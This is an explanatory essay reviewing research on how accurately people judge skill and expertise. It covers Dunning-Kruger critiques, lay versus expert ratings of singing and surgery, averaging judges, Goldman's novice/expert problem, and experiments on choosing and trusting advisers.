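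Kruger and Dunning anticipated the regression argument. They accepted that regression made some overestimation virtually certain, but argued that regression alone would produce errors of similar size at both ends, whereas the errors in their humour study were much larger at the bottom. The critics reply that most people also think they are better than average. This raises estimates at all levels, which adds to the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top.

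Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested that answer in 2006 by varying the difficulty of the task. On difficult tasks, people at every level thought they had done badly compared with others, so the best performers misjudged their standing more than the worst performers did. The researchers concluded that people at all levels of skill are about equally prone to error, and that the difficulty of the task largely determines who appears to misjudge their standing most.

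Dunning replies in Patton and Dunning that critics overlook established ways to correct for statistical noise. One is to use a second measure of the same skill, such as a student's average grade over many courses, on which bad luck in one exam has little effect. When economists applied this correction to students' predictions of their exam grades, the weaker students were still more overconfident than the stronger ones, so regression doesn't explain the whole effect, at least among those students.

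These objections apply much less to the grammar-grading experiment. In a study of self-assessment, an unlucky score puts a student in the bottom group and also makes their estimate look too high. In the grading experiment, a student's own score decided only which group they joined. Their errors were measured by comparing the marks they gave five other people with those people's scores. Luck would have put some good grammarians in the bottom group and some weaker ones in the top group, making the two groups harder to tell apart. Burson and colleagues' point about difficulty could affect the total errors but not the correlations, since marking everyone too low leaves the correlations unchanged, as it did for Judge A.

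Dunning's logic-test result is more open to other explanations. Nobody can overestimate a perfect score, so every mistake about a perfect performer lowers the average estimate. Unsure judges may also sensibly guess closer to the middle of the scale, which would lower their estimates of the best performers. But the mistakes would have to be very large to lower the average by seven or eight marks. Guessing towards the middle should also have raised the estimates for the person who scored 4, but according to Dunning, the judges estimated that score correctly.

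### Players who know their own ratings

Most people in these studies had little idea how they compared with others, but tournament chess players know because their federations publish their ratings. For *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025), Heck, Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. On average, the players put their true ability 89 Elo points above their ratings. They expected to outscore an opponent with the same rating by nearly two to one, although the rating system predicts an even result.

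About 60 per cent of the players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*. Some of that 60 per cent could have been right, since a rating takes time to catch up with a player who is improving. Heck and colleagues therefore checked the ratings a year later, and only 11.3 per cent of the overconfident players had reached the level they had claimed.

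The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and the top-rated players were well calibrated. Regression to the mean may contribute to that difference, but it can't explain the average overestimate of 89 points, because it would lower the strong players' estimates as well as raise the weak players'. *Unskilled and optimistic* describes an earlier study in which Park and Santos-Pinto asked chess and poker players to predict their final scores before a tournament. Their predictions were also too high, and the weaker chess players were more overconfident.

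These players could rank any two strangers correctly by looking up their ratings, but they made mistakes when comparing other people with themselves. A player rated 1500 who claims a true strength of 1589 will regard an opponent rated 1550 as slightly weaker, although the opponent's expected score is about 57 per cent. The same player will easily recognise that someone rated 2000 is better.

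## How do lay judges compare with expert judges?

Kruger and Dunning's student graders had at least taken the grammar test themselves. Many judges, such as viewers voting in a television singing contest or patients rating a surgeon, have no training in the skill they judge. Studies comparing lay judges like these with experts found the two groups almost equally accurate in some fields, but in others the lay judges could barely tell a specialist from a trainee.

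### Singing, checked against measurements

*Layman versus Professional Musician* (Larrouy-Maestri, Magis and colleagues, 2015) asked 18 people with little or no musical training to score 166 recordings of untrained singers performing "Happy Birthday" on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 9 (very accurate). Eighteen musicians, singers and vocal coaches had already scored the same recordings. For ground truth, the researchers measured the pitch of every note with software, compared each interval (the step between two notes) with the correct one, and counted how often the singer drifted into another key.

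The average score from only three experts correlated at about 0.83 with the size of the interval errors and 0.81 with the number of key changes, and singers who made fewer mistakes got better scores. For the lay listeners, the correlations were about 0.79 and 0.71. Lay listeners differed more from one another, so a small lay panel was less dependable than a small expert one. When the lay listeners repeated the task one to two weeks later, they agreed with each other more closely, but their scores came no closer to the measurements.

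The musicians also used more of the available information. Interval errors and key changes both lowered the scores they gave, whereas only interval errors had a clear independent effect on the lay listeners' scores. Together, the measurements explained about 81 per cent of the variation in the musicians' scores and 67 per cent in the lay listeners'.

This was a favourable test for lay judges. Almost everyone knows the song, and the researchers had excluded listeners who could not carry the tune themselves. The singers' average error on the intervals ranged widely, from a tenth of a semitone to nearly four semitones. The singers were also amateurs, so most of the lay listeners were judging people at roughly their own level. Listeners who can hear that an amateur is out of tune may not be able to rank two opera singers.

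### Surgery, where most lay ratings failed

Surgeons learn from having experts review videos of their operations, but experts have little time for it. Lay reviewers are far quicker to find. In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023), online workers produced 1,984 ratings of video clips in less than two days, while nine specialists took three and a half months to produce 128 clip ratings and 16 assessments of full-length videos.

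Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023), in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, tested whether lay ratings are good enough to replace expert ones. They recorded 15 surgeons removing a prostate on a robotic simulator. Five were trainees who had never performed robotic surgery, five were experienced robotic surgeons who had never done this operation, and five were specialists in it. The lay judges were 149 Danish volunteers with a median age of 65. Each scored ten five-minute videos, drawn from three stages of the operation, on qualities such as efficiency and the coordination of both hands, giving each video a total between 5 and 25. Two surgeons experienced in the operation scored all 45 videos.

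After each video, the volunteers also said whether they would trust the doctor to perform robotic surgery on them. They said yes in 49 per cent of ratings for trainees and 52 per cent each for general robotic surgeons and specialists.

Their scores were not much more informative. Olsen and colleagues made nine comparisons, one for each pair of groups at each stage, and found a statistically significant difference in only one, between trainees and specialists. That single result could easily be due to chance. The two surgeons' scores did separate trainees from specialists, but not clearly either group from the middle one.

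The comparison was somewhat unfair to the volunteers. With five surgeons in each group, only a large difference could reach significance. The researchers also added the surgeons' scores across all three stages but tested the volunteers' scores one stage at a time, because they considered the volunteers' scores too unreliable to combine. Adding up the volunteers' average scores in the same way gives 47.5 for the trainees, 48.3 for the general robotic surgeons and 51.7 for the specialists. These totals rise with experience, although the gaps may be due to chance. The answers about trust show no similar pattern.

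Several earlier studies found that crowds could identify the best and worst surgeons. Olsen and colleagues point out that most of these studies used basic exercises, such as moving pegs, and compared experts with complete beginners. But they also cite a study of real prostate operations in which lay raters detected differences in skill, so the evidence on full operations is mixed.

Ketel and colleagues cut recordings of eight real operations into 64 clips. Each operation removed part of the oesophagus, the tube that carries food to the stomach. About 31 online workers and two specialists scored each clip from 4 to 20. Both groups' scores averaged 14.34, but the specialists' scores for individual clips ranged from 7.5 to 19.5, while the workers' average scores ranged only from 12.8 to 15.6. Averaging 31 people's scores narrows the range because extreme opinions cancel out, but it would not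 have removed differences that most of the workers could see. Like Judge B in the invented example of the five students, the workers were right about the overall level but hardly distinguished one performance from another.

The researchers then compared the total scores for each operation with other information about it.

| Compared with | Correlation with workers' scores | Correlation with specialists' scores |
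|---|---|---|
| Surgical team's experience | 0.29 | −0.09 |
| Blood loss | −0.39 | −0.81 |
| Length of operation | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Detailed expert assessment of the full video | 0.19 | 0.76 |

Ketel and colleagues predicted a range for each of 36 such correlations, most of them involving parts of the scores. Five of the workers' correlations and 20 of the specialists' fell within the predicted range, both below the 75 per cent pass mark the researchers had set. Four of the specialists' misses were correlations with blood loss that were stronger than predicted.

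Eight operations are too few for precise estimates. The workers' true correlation with blood loss could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.88 and 0.52. The specialists' correlation of 0.76 with the detailed assessment is less impressive than it looks, because the same specialists made that assessment. Blood loss is the better test because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the specialists did well on it.

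Neither Ketel and colleagues nor Olsen and colleagues tested whether lay ratings predict complications, which patients care about most. The prostate study took place on a simulator, and the oesophagus study recorded blood loss and operating time. Ketel and colleagues do cite earlier research linking poorer surgical performance to worse patient outcomes in complex keyhole operations, which is a reason to take expert ratings seriously.

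### When experts set the standard

In many fields, researchers have no measured outcome, such as blood loss, to compare ratings with, so they treat the experts' opinion as correct. A lay judge who scores badly on such a test has disagreed with the experts but is not necessarily wrong.

In *Experts and Novices Use the Same Factors–But Differently–To Evaluate Pearl Quality*, Tani, Nagai and colleagues (2014) asked eight pearl experts and eleven novices to sort ten pearls from best to worst. Most of the experts were farmers or dealers, and the novices were ten scientists and a university clerk. Everyone sorted each of two sets of pearls five times. A judge was counted as right about a pearl if they put it in the same half of the ranking as the experts' own average did. The experts were right about 77 per cent of the pearls and the novices about 52 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Five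 of the eleven novices scored below 50 per cent, and the paper describes their rankings as running opposite to the experts'.

Each novice ranked the same pearls in much the same order every time, which suggests stable preferences, but those preferences differed from the experts'. The instructions encouraged this difference, since the researchers told the novices to rank the pearls by their own taste and the experts to apply professional criteria. Each expert had also helped to set the standard, yet one of the eight experts ranked the pearls in roughly the opposite order to the rest. The novices would be a poor guide to what a dealer will pay for a pearl, but they may not be wrong about which pearls are beautiful.

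Experts often disagree, so any one of them is an unreliable standard. *Reliability of Judging in DanceSport* (2019) examined the marks that 18 judges gave the 12 best couples at an international dance competition. The average correlation between judges was only 0.48. The couples were probably close in skill, which makes disagreement more likely. But a lay judge whose marks correlated at 0.48 with those of one of these experts would have matched that expert as well as a typical colleague did.

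Training lay judges to agree with experts has the same limitation. Pacific Standard's *Can You Learn to Judge Creativity?* describes an experiment in which amateurs had a short lesson on the components of creativity and then practised rating children's paintings. The researchers then told them the "actual" creativity of each painting, meaning an expert panel's opinion. The amateurs' ratings moved closer to the panel's, so they had learned to predict the panel's opinions, including any bias in them.

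In sport, judgments can be checked against who won rather than a panel's opinion. In one experiment, researchers showed fencing experts and novices five-second clips of matches and asked them to pick the winner, without telling them the score or anything about the fencers. The experts did only slightly better. In a follow-up, people who knew nothing about fencing picked the winner more often than chance, possibly by noticing who looked more competitive and confident. However, the researchers had used the first experiment to choose the clips for the second, so non-fencers might not do as well with clips picked at random.

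In Tsay's 2013 study, as described by Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), people tried to pick the winner from six-second excerpts of the top three performers in piano competitions. They were right 46 per cent of the time with silent video and 28 per cent with sound alone, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Mehr and colleagues reported in 2018 that they could not replicate this result with mostly the same recordings, although Chiba and colleagues think the replication data allow other interpretations.

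Even if the effect is real, the winners were the pianists a jury had preferred. The Incidental Economist's *How we judge musical performances* quotes a passage from the original research saying that experts and novices alike judge such performances quickly from what they see. If so, people watching silent video could match the jury's decision because both were responding to the pianists' appearance, and the result would be little evidence of anyone's ability to judge the playing. In fencing, by contrast, a confident manner can impress a viewer but doesn't determine who scores the touches.

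### What averaging many judges can repair

Organisations that use lay judges usually average the opinions of several. How much this helps depends on why individual judges are wrong.

Suppose two singers deserve 6 and 5 on a nine-point scale, and each lay judge's score for each singer has an independent random error, typically about 2 points. A single judge puts the better singer first only about 64 per cent of the time. With 25 judges, the errors largely cancel when the scores are averaged. The typical error in the average is 2 points divided by the square root of 25, or 0.4 points.

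Now suppose the weaker singer has a confident manner, and every judge unknowingly adds 2 points for it. On average, the judges will give that singer 7 and the better one 6. The table shows how often a panel's average score puts the better singer first in each case.

| Number of judges | Random errors only | Random errors and a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 9 | 86% | 14% |
| 25 | 96% | 4% |
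| 100 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With a shared mistake, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong singer. If *s* is the typical random error, *b* the shared error and *n* the number of judges, the average squared error of the panel's score is:

*b*² + *s*²/*n*

Adding judges reduces the second term but leaves the first unchanged. A shared mistake that affects every performer equally, like Judge A's, makes the scores wrong but doesn't change the ranking. Mistakes distort the ranking when they favour some performers over others.

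Averaging also can't add information that none of the judges has. If 31 people can't tell good surgery from bad, their average scores will be nearly the same for every surgeon. The average scores for the oesophagus operations came close to this.

Averaging judges' scores worked well in *Video-Based Communication Assessment of Physician Error Disclosure Skills by Crowdsourced Laypeople* (White, King and colleagues, 2022). Twenty doctors in training recorded what they would say to a patient after overlooking early signs of breast cancer on her scan. Forty-two lay listeners recruited online scored the recordings for qualities such as honesty and sympathy, as did eight people who had experienced serious medical harm themselves or in their families. The second group marked more strictly, but the two groups' average scores for the doctors had a correlation of 0.82.

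The researchers also estimated reliability, which here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between doctors. With eight lay listeners and three answers from each doctor, it was 0.60. Their figures imply that it would be only about 0.20 with one listener, and that no number of listeners could raise it above about 0.83, because three answers are a small sample of how a doctor talks to patients. Twelve listeners and nine answers would give 0.75. These estimates apply to a filtered crowd, since the researchers had excluded 17 of the 59 people they recruited, mostly because their ratings were incomplete or looked careless.

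Judges can also agree closely and still be wrong. In *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women*, people rated how intelligent 40 men and 40 women looked from their faces. The average ratings from male and female raters had a correlation of 0.88. For women's faces, however, perceived intelligence had a correlation of 0.90 with attractiveness and was not associated with IQ. Adding more raters would therefore not have made the ratings a better measure of the women's intelligence.

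*The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions* (Mutter and Hübner, 2024) found a similar pattern for creativity. In the study, 55 people arranged seven black discs into the most creative picture they could, and 50 others rated the pictures for creativity. The two groups of raters with the least experience of art and design largely agreed with each other, but tended to give higher ratings to pictures by less experienced makers. The correlations between their ratings and the makers' experience were −0.35 and −0.28, compared with 0.24 for expert raters.

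Averaging more non-experts would therefore favour inexperienced makers more consistently. This is less clearly a mistake than in the case of IQ, because the makers reported their own experience and an experienced designer can still make a dull picture. When a separate group tried to make beautiful pictures instead, experts and non-experts agreed fairly well in their ratings, and neither group's ratings were related to the makers' experience.

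### Do skilled performers make better judges?

If judging draws on the same ability as performing, lay judges with more of that ability should judge better. Intelligence is a convenient test case because researchers can give the same tests to the judges and the people they judge.

Most people are not very good at judging other people's traits. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites research in which acquaintances' ratings correlated at 0.29 with tested intelligence. Judging from faces alone is even harder, with an average correlation of 0.13 for the 89 raters in *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces*. Individual raters ranged from −0.44 to 0.46, but much of that spread was probably chance, because each saw only 30 faces.

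*Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of who judges intelligence most accurately. Christoph Heine and colleagues showed 198 people one-minute videos of 50 others reading a weather report, explaining the word "symmetry" or doing similar tasks. More intelligent judges were more accurate, and so were those who were better at recognising emotions. Accurate judges relied heavily on how clearly the speakers spoke and on what they said. The effects were small. A forum summary, *The good judge of intelligence*, puts all the correlations between judges' traits and their accuracy at 0.23 or below, which means that no single trait explained more than about 5 per cent of the differences in accuracy. These correlations also don't show whether less intelligent judges had particular trouble judging people more intelligent than themselves.

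In Stemler and Kaufman's *Are Creative People Better than Others at Recognizing Creative Work?* (2020), 142 people rated captions that experts had already classified as high or low in quality. People who scored higher on any of three measures of creativity gave the poor captions lower ratings than others did, but they did not give the good captions significantly higher ones. Their advantage was mainly in rejecting bad work, just as people who knew more science in Patton and Dunning's research were mainly better at rejecting false headlines.

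This differs from Dunning's logic test, in which judges underrated the best papers, perhaps because someone rating a caption has no correct caption in mind to compare it with. Alternatively, creative people may mark harder. They might then have appreciated the good captions more than other people did but given them similar ratings because they were stricter.

### When expertise gets in the way

Expertise may also make some judgements worse. *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers* (Larson and Billeter, 2017) found that expertise made judges more accurate in high-level competitions but less accurate in low-level ones.

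They explain this with adaptation-level theory, which holds that people perceive things relative to the level they are used to and distinguish less finely between things far from it. Someone who steps indoors from bright sunlight sees a dim room as uniformly dark, while a person already inside can make out the furniture. Learning a skill similarly moves a judge's reference point towards ideal performance. Two beginners may sound equally bad to a concert violinist, while another beginner can hear that one is clearly better.

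The effect could reverse experts' usual advantage. Suppose skill runs from level 1 to level 10, and judges see a one-level difference at full size near their reference point, but the difference they see shrinks by 20 per cent with each level further away. An expert whose reference point is level 9 would see about a quarter of the difference between levels 2 and 3, while a beginner whose reference point is level 3 would see all of it. Between levels 8 and 9, the expert would see the full difference and the beginner about a third of it.

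Yudkowsky conjectured that judges have trouble telling apart levels far above their own. On Larson and Billeter's account, experts also find levels far below theirs hard to distinguish. The account also implies that experts should mark more harshly, because most performances fall short of their reference point, and Larson and Billeter found that they did. Mutter and Hübner's experts were also harsher. They gave the pictures an average creativity rating of 28 out of 100, while the other groups' averages were between 41 and 44.

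The singing study is a counterexample on both points. The singers were amateurs, but the musicians' scores matched the measurements more closely than the lay listeners' did, and the musicians were more lenient. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues suggest that musicians may make allowances for people without training, while lay listeners compare them with professional recordings. The expert panel also included vocal coaches, who may be used to hearing weak singing. If this familiarity is the reason, a teacher of beginners should judge beginners better than an equally skilled performer who never teaches.

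### Which tasks suit lay judges

Familiarity with a skill seems to matter more than its prestige. People hear singing throughout their lives and learn what sounds in tune without lessons, but hardly anyone outside medicine has watched a surgeon rebuild an oesophagus. Similarly, most people have read many stories, but few have had to think about how a mousetrap works. When people with some experience in a field but no recognised standing as experts rated short stories, their ratings were an acceptable substitute for experts' ratings. The results were mixed when they rated mousetrap designs.

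Large differences between performers also help lay judges. Tani and colleagues left the lowest grade of pearls out of their experiment because a preliminary check had shown that it was easy to tell from the others. The novices would probably have looked much more competent if the experiment had included it. So a lay judge may be able to avoid the worst performers in a field without being able to choose among the good ones.

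For some tasks, the lay audience's reaction is part of the quality being judged. When a doctor apologises for a mistake, the quality of the apology depends largely on whether the patient finds it sincere, which the patient can judge without medical training. The same patient may have no idea whether the doctor's plan for treating their cancer is sound, and a good apology could easily influence their opinion of it.

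The evidence doesn't show how much each of these features matters on its own. "Happy Birthday" was both familiar and sung at widely varying levels of skill, and the surgery was both unfamiliar and complex. Researchers could separate these features by asking lay listeners to rank professional singers of nearly equal accuracy, or lay viewers to compare surgeons of very different ability performing the same full operation. The evidence is also most limited where a lay judge has most at stake, such as when a patient is choosing between two qualified surgeons. The surgical studies covered only 15 surgeons on a simulator and eight operations by a team of four.

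## How can someone choose an expert without being able to check the work?

A patient who can't judge an operation can still look for evidence about the surgeon. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a philosophy paper, describes two ways to decide whom to believe when experts disagree: assess the issue itself, or assess the experts. A layperson has little hope of settling the issue because the experts' training gives them a large advantage, so philosophers have concentrated on how to assess the experts.

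Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none firm enough to rely on, and can't become an expert before deciding. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a novice may still have reasons to think that one expert's case is better than the other's. He lists five sources of such reasons:

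- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- evidence of interests and biases
- track records

### Arguments, numbers and credentials

A novice listening to two experts argue usually can't tell whether their technical claims are true, but may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is a sign, though not proof, of greater expertise. The novice still has to recognise whether an answer meets the objection, and could be misled by a speaker who replies to everything confidently but irrelevantly. Goldman is even more wary of quick, smooth delivery, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

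Counting how many other experts agree seems safer, but Goldman shows that the count can be worthless. Suppose an expert, X, believes a claim. By the rules of probability, the novice should multiply the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

P(X believes it, if it is true) / P(X believes it, if it is false)

If a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply the odds again, by:

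P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

A disciple who believes whatever X believes will agree whether X is right or wrong, so the second ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of someone who agrees with X 80 per cent of the time either way. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong than when X is right.

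For example, suppose that every expert is right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that the novice starts with no preference. One expert's support for a claim raises its probability to 70 per cent, and a second, independent expert's support raises it to about 84 per cent. A hundred disciples who just repeat the first expert's view would leave it at 70 per cent. If three independent experts support a claim and a guru with a hundred such disciples rejects it, the novice should still consider it about 84 per cent likely.

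To do this sum, a novice needs to know how the experts formed their opinions, which is hard to see from outside. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we could assume experts formed their opinions independently unless we have evidence that they didn't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third expert. People can also make a view look more widely tested than it is by gathering enough signatures from like-minded people.

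Credentials also depend on agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. The novice therefore has to know which institutions deserve trust. Larrick and Feiler's astrologer, for example, could found a college with nine others and award degrees. Goldman cites a 1994 critique by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that cast doubt on the expertise of mental health professionals despite their many credentials.

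### Motives

Goldman thinks that if only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the other. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The difference is large enough to justify asking who funded a study, though it doesn't show which conclusions were wrong, since companies may have chosen to fund studies of their most promising drugs.

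Even without understanding the subject, a novice can often find out who pays an expert. But experts can hide their interests, and those on both sides of a dispute may have them. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder to detect, because the other experts a novice might consult share it. Someone with no reason to lie may still know nothing about the subject.

### Track records

Goldman considers track records potentially the best of the five. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers, even if they couldn't have worked them out themselves, because a question can be hard at one time and easy later. In 2001, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair.

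Successes are most convincing when there were many possible answers. A doctor who picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands is unlikely to have done so by guessing. A verified expert can also help identify others by training newcomers and assessing colleagues, and the credentials they give are then evidence of skill.

A record can still mislead if the novice sees only part of it. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, on average one will get all ten right and can advertise a perfect record. The novice needs to know how many others tried and whether the expert has left out any failures. Often the novice has no record to consult. Goldman notes that a juror can't investigate how often each expert witness has been right. He calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

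### Can money buy expertise?

John Wentworth, a researcher and blogger, is more pessimistic. In *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020), he describes fields where outsiders struggle to judge performance and many people claim to be experts, some of them sincerely. A buyer without expertise can't reliably get good work in such a field, however much they pay. Studying the subject first may not help, because the false experts also teach it.

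Wentworth's main example comes from 1774, when smallpox was spreading in England and France. Benjamin Jesty, a farmer in Dorset, knew that people who had caught cowpox from cows did not get smallpox. He scratched the arms of his wife and two children and rubbed in pus from an infected cow. They never caught smallpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that May. Wentworth argues that even if the king had offered a fortune for protection, he could not have told Jesty from the many people selling useless remedies, and his doctors would probably have advised against Jesty. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth's follow-up, makes the same point about Jeff Bezos and a cure for cancer. Someone may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure within five years, but Bezos can't tell that person from the thousands who wrongly think they know.

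Several readers replied that a buyer can pay for results instead. Bezos could offer a prize for a cure and let researchers borrow the money they need. He would only have to recognise a cure, which is Goldman's point about the air conditioner. For medicines, a buyer can pay for a randomised trial, which gives the treatment to randomly chosen patients and compares them with the rest. Wentworth accepts that trials made medical treatments much easier to judge, but Louis had no earlier trials to consult and only one life. Another reader pointed out that judging a trial also takes skill, since researchers can leave out unfavourable results.

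Paying for results works less well when the results come late. According to Wentworth, the main difference between good and bad software engineers is how much their programs later cost to maintain and extend. Buyers usually discover this difference only after they have paid.

Contests can reveal skill sooner. One reader mentioned the public duels of sixteenth-century mathematicians, who set each other problems, and a YouTube presenter who shows how easily he can open popular locks. Wentworth objected that contests reward whatever is easy to demonstrate. Locks may not be a building's weak point, and the winner of a mathematical duel may be poor at finding problems worth solving. The reader answered that a contest can still be a good place to start. He had wanted to learn a Chinese system of exercise but couldn't tell real knowledge from nonsense, so he found a tai chi teacher whose pupil had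 won a tournament. He learned enough there to improve his balance, and could then recognise a better teacher in a park.

People can also sometimes test an ability they don't have. Suppose a colour-blind person has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them. They show a friend the balls, put them behind their back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask whether they were swapped. A friend who sees no difference would have about one chance in a million of answering correctly 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers show that the friend can tell the balls apart, though not how. A buyer could test a wine expert by serving the same wines twice in unmarked glasses and comparing the ratings. An expert whose ratings don't match is probably bluffing, but one whose ratings do match may still have odd taste, like the novices who ranked pearls consistently.

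Wentworth recommends some basic reading, which he thinks is enough to expose a surprising number of bad security experts. His example is a web comic about passwords, which explains that four common words chosen at random can be both hard to guess and easy to remember. But he thinks there is no full substitute for becoming an expert if you want to tell the best security experts from the average ones.

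Wentworth offers examples rather than measurements, and "cannot distinguish" is too strong for many fields, since even lay judges can often avoid the worst performers. His argument is most convincing where the buyer has only one chance or the results take years to appear.

### Trusting the adviser who agrees

Goldman's novice has no opinion to compare with the experts' answers. Most people have at least a hunch, and they may judge advisers by whether they share it. Suppose a person is right on a two-way question with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that they agree is:

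*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The earlier formula for a judge who marks by their own answers applies here, with two options per question. Someone who is right 71 per cent of the time will agree with an 80 per cent accurate adviser on about 63 per cent of questions, and with a 60 per cent accurate adviser on about 54 per cent. They will therefore agree more often with the better adviser, but the 20-point gap in accuracy becomes a gap of only about 8 points in agreement.

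Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people learn about advisers this way. Participants briefly saw two boxes of dots and said which held more. They then heard advice from one of four computer-controlled advisers and could change their answer. Half the participants got feedback after each question. In the first experiment, with 46 people, participants rated accurate advisers as more competent, and those advisers had more influence on the final answers. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two groups, although the effect of accuracy on ratings fell just short of statistical significance in the group without feedback.

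The second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants got about 70% of the questions right, then programmed the advisers as follows.

| Adviser | Agreements when the participant is right (out of 7) | Agreements when the participant is wrong (out of 3) | Correct advice (out of 10) | Total agreements (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
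| Accurate, often agrees | 6.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 5.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |

The most useful adviser is the accurate one who agrees with the participant less often, because that adviser is usually right when the participant is wrong. The inaccurate adviser who often agrees makes the same mistakes as the participant.

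Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them as more competent and did not reliably rate accurate advisers above inaccurate ones. Accuracy had only a small effect on how far they followed the advice. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings much more, but participants still favoured advisers who agreed with them, even over equally accurate advisers who agreed less.

Participants' own confidence also affected what they learned about advisers. In a third experiment, three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but on different questions. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree with answers they felt sure of. With feedback, they preferred the one who tended to agree with answers they felt unsure of. Pescetelli and Yeung think it is reasonable to give more weight to agreement on answers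 one is sure of, since those answers are more often right. This approach goes wrong when the adviser is likely to make the same mistakes as the person being advised.

In *Psychology of advisor choice*, Jaquiery partly replicated these experiments, which measured ratings and influence, and also let participants choose an adviser. In the dots task, 50 people who received no feedback chose between an adviser who was right 80 per cent of the time and one who was right 60 per cent of the time. They picked the more accurate adviser in 57 per cent of choices. They had a stronger preference for whichever adviser appeared at the top of the screen, whom they picked 65 per cent of the time. Another 50 people chose between two equally accurate advisers, one of whom agreed with them more often, and picked that adviser 61 per cent of the time.

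The results were different when 62 people had to say whether historical events happened before or after a given date. Those who had received feedback chose the accurate adviser 67 per cent of the time, while those without feedback did so 45 per cent of the time, which was no different from chance. Jaquiery suggests that the questions were too hard for people to judge advisers by their own answers, and the agreement formula supports this. Participants were right only about 60 per cent of the time and got advice from each adviser on 14 questions, so the better adviser would be expected to agree with them on only about half a question more than the other adviser. In the dots task, the expected difference was about five questions out of 60.

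By mistake, the accurate adviser was always at the top of the screen in the dates task. That may have raised the 67 per cent figure, but both groups saw the same layout, so position alone can't easily explain why feedback made such a difference.

### Advisers who compete for influence

The advisers in these experiments were programs with nothing to gain. Real advisers often want clients, and they can choose how confident to sound. According to research cited in *Trust is a two way street*, people take confidence as a sign of accuracy, although the two are at most weakly related, and advisers sometimes exaggerate their confidence to gain influence.

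Suppose two advisers compete for the same client, who follows one and ignores the other. The ignored adviser may win the client over by being confidently right and has little to lose by being confidently wrong, so he or she has the stronger reason to exaggerate confidence. A client who has just lost faith in one adviser should be careful about relying on the other's certainty. The client could detect the exaggeration by comparing each adviser's stated confidence with the results, but only if the client can find out what the results were.

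### Chess players who refused good advice

Even people who know which adviser is better may not follow the advice. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) studied 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon. Each player evaluated 20 positions from past games, choosing from four options: a slight or a large advantage for White or for Black. A chess engine provided the answer key. After each set of ten, the players saw an adviser's answers to the same positions and had four minutes to revise their own. The researchers picked one of each player's answers at random and paid $10 if it was right.

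One adviser was an International Master who was rated 2335, higher than any of the players, and got 75 per cent of the positions right. The other was an unrated casual player who got 15 per cent right, fewer than random guessing would. Every player saw one set of answers from each adviser. The researchers told about half the players which adviser was which, and told the rest only that each set was equally likely to have come from either adviser.

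The master's advice helped, but much less than it could have.

| | Higher-rated half | Lower-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the master's advice | 41.2% | 32.9% |
| Correct after the master's advice | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Further gain available from using advice well | 22.0 points | 30.0 points |

The weaker players had more to gain, but both groups improved by 9.6 points, so the gap between them stayed the same. The study was too small to rule out a modest narrowing. The last row assumes that players follow the adviser whenever the adviser's success rate is higher than their own. Players couldn't have applied this rule exactly, because they knew the master's rating but not his success rate.

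Still, the rating was a strong hint. When players knew the advice came from the master and disagreed with it, the lower-rated half kept their own answer 47 per cent of the time and the higher-rated half 53 per cent. They did take the adviser into account, because they kept their answers about 80 per cent of the time when they knew the casual player disagreed. When they didn't know who the adviser was, Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. This is close to what Muireall's proposed experiment would have tested, although these players saw only one adviser's answers at a time and were given no explanations.

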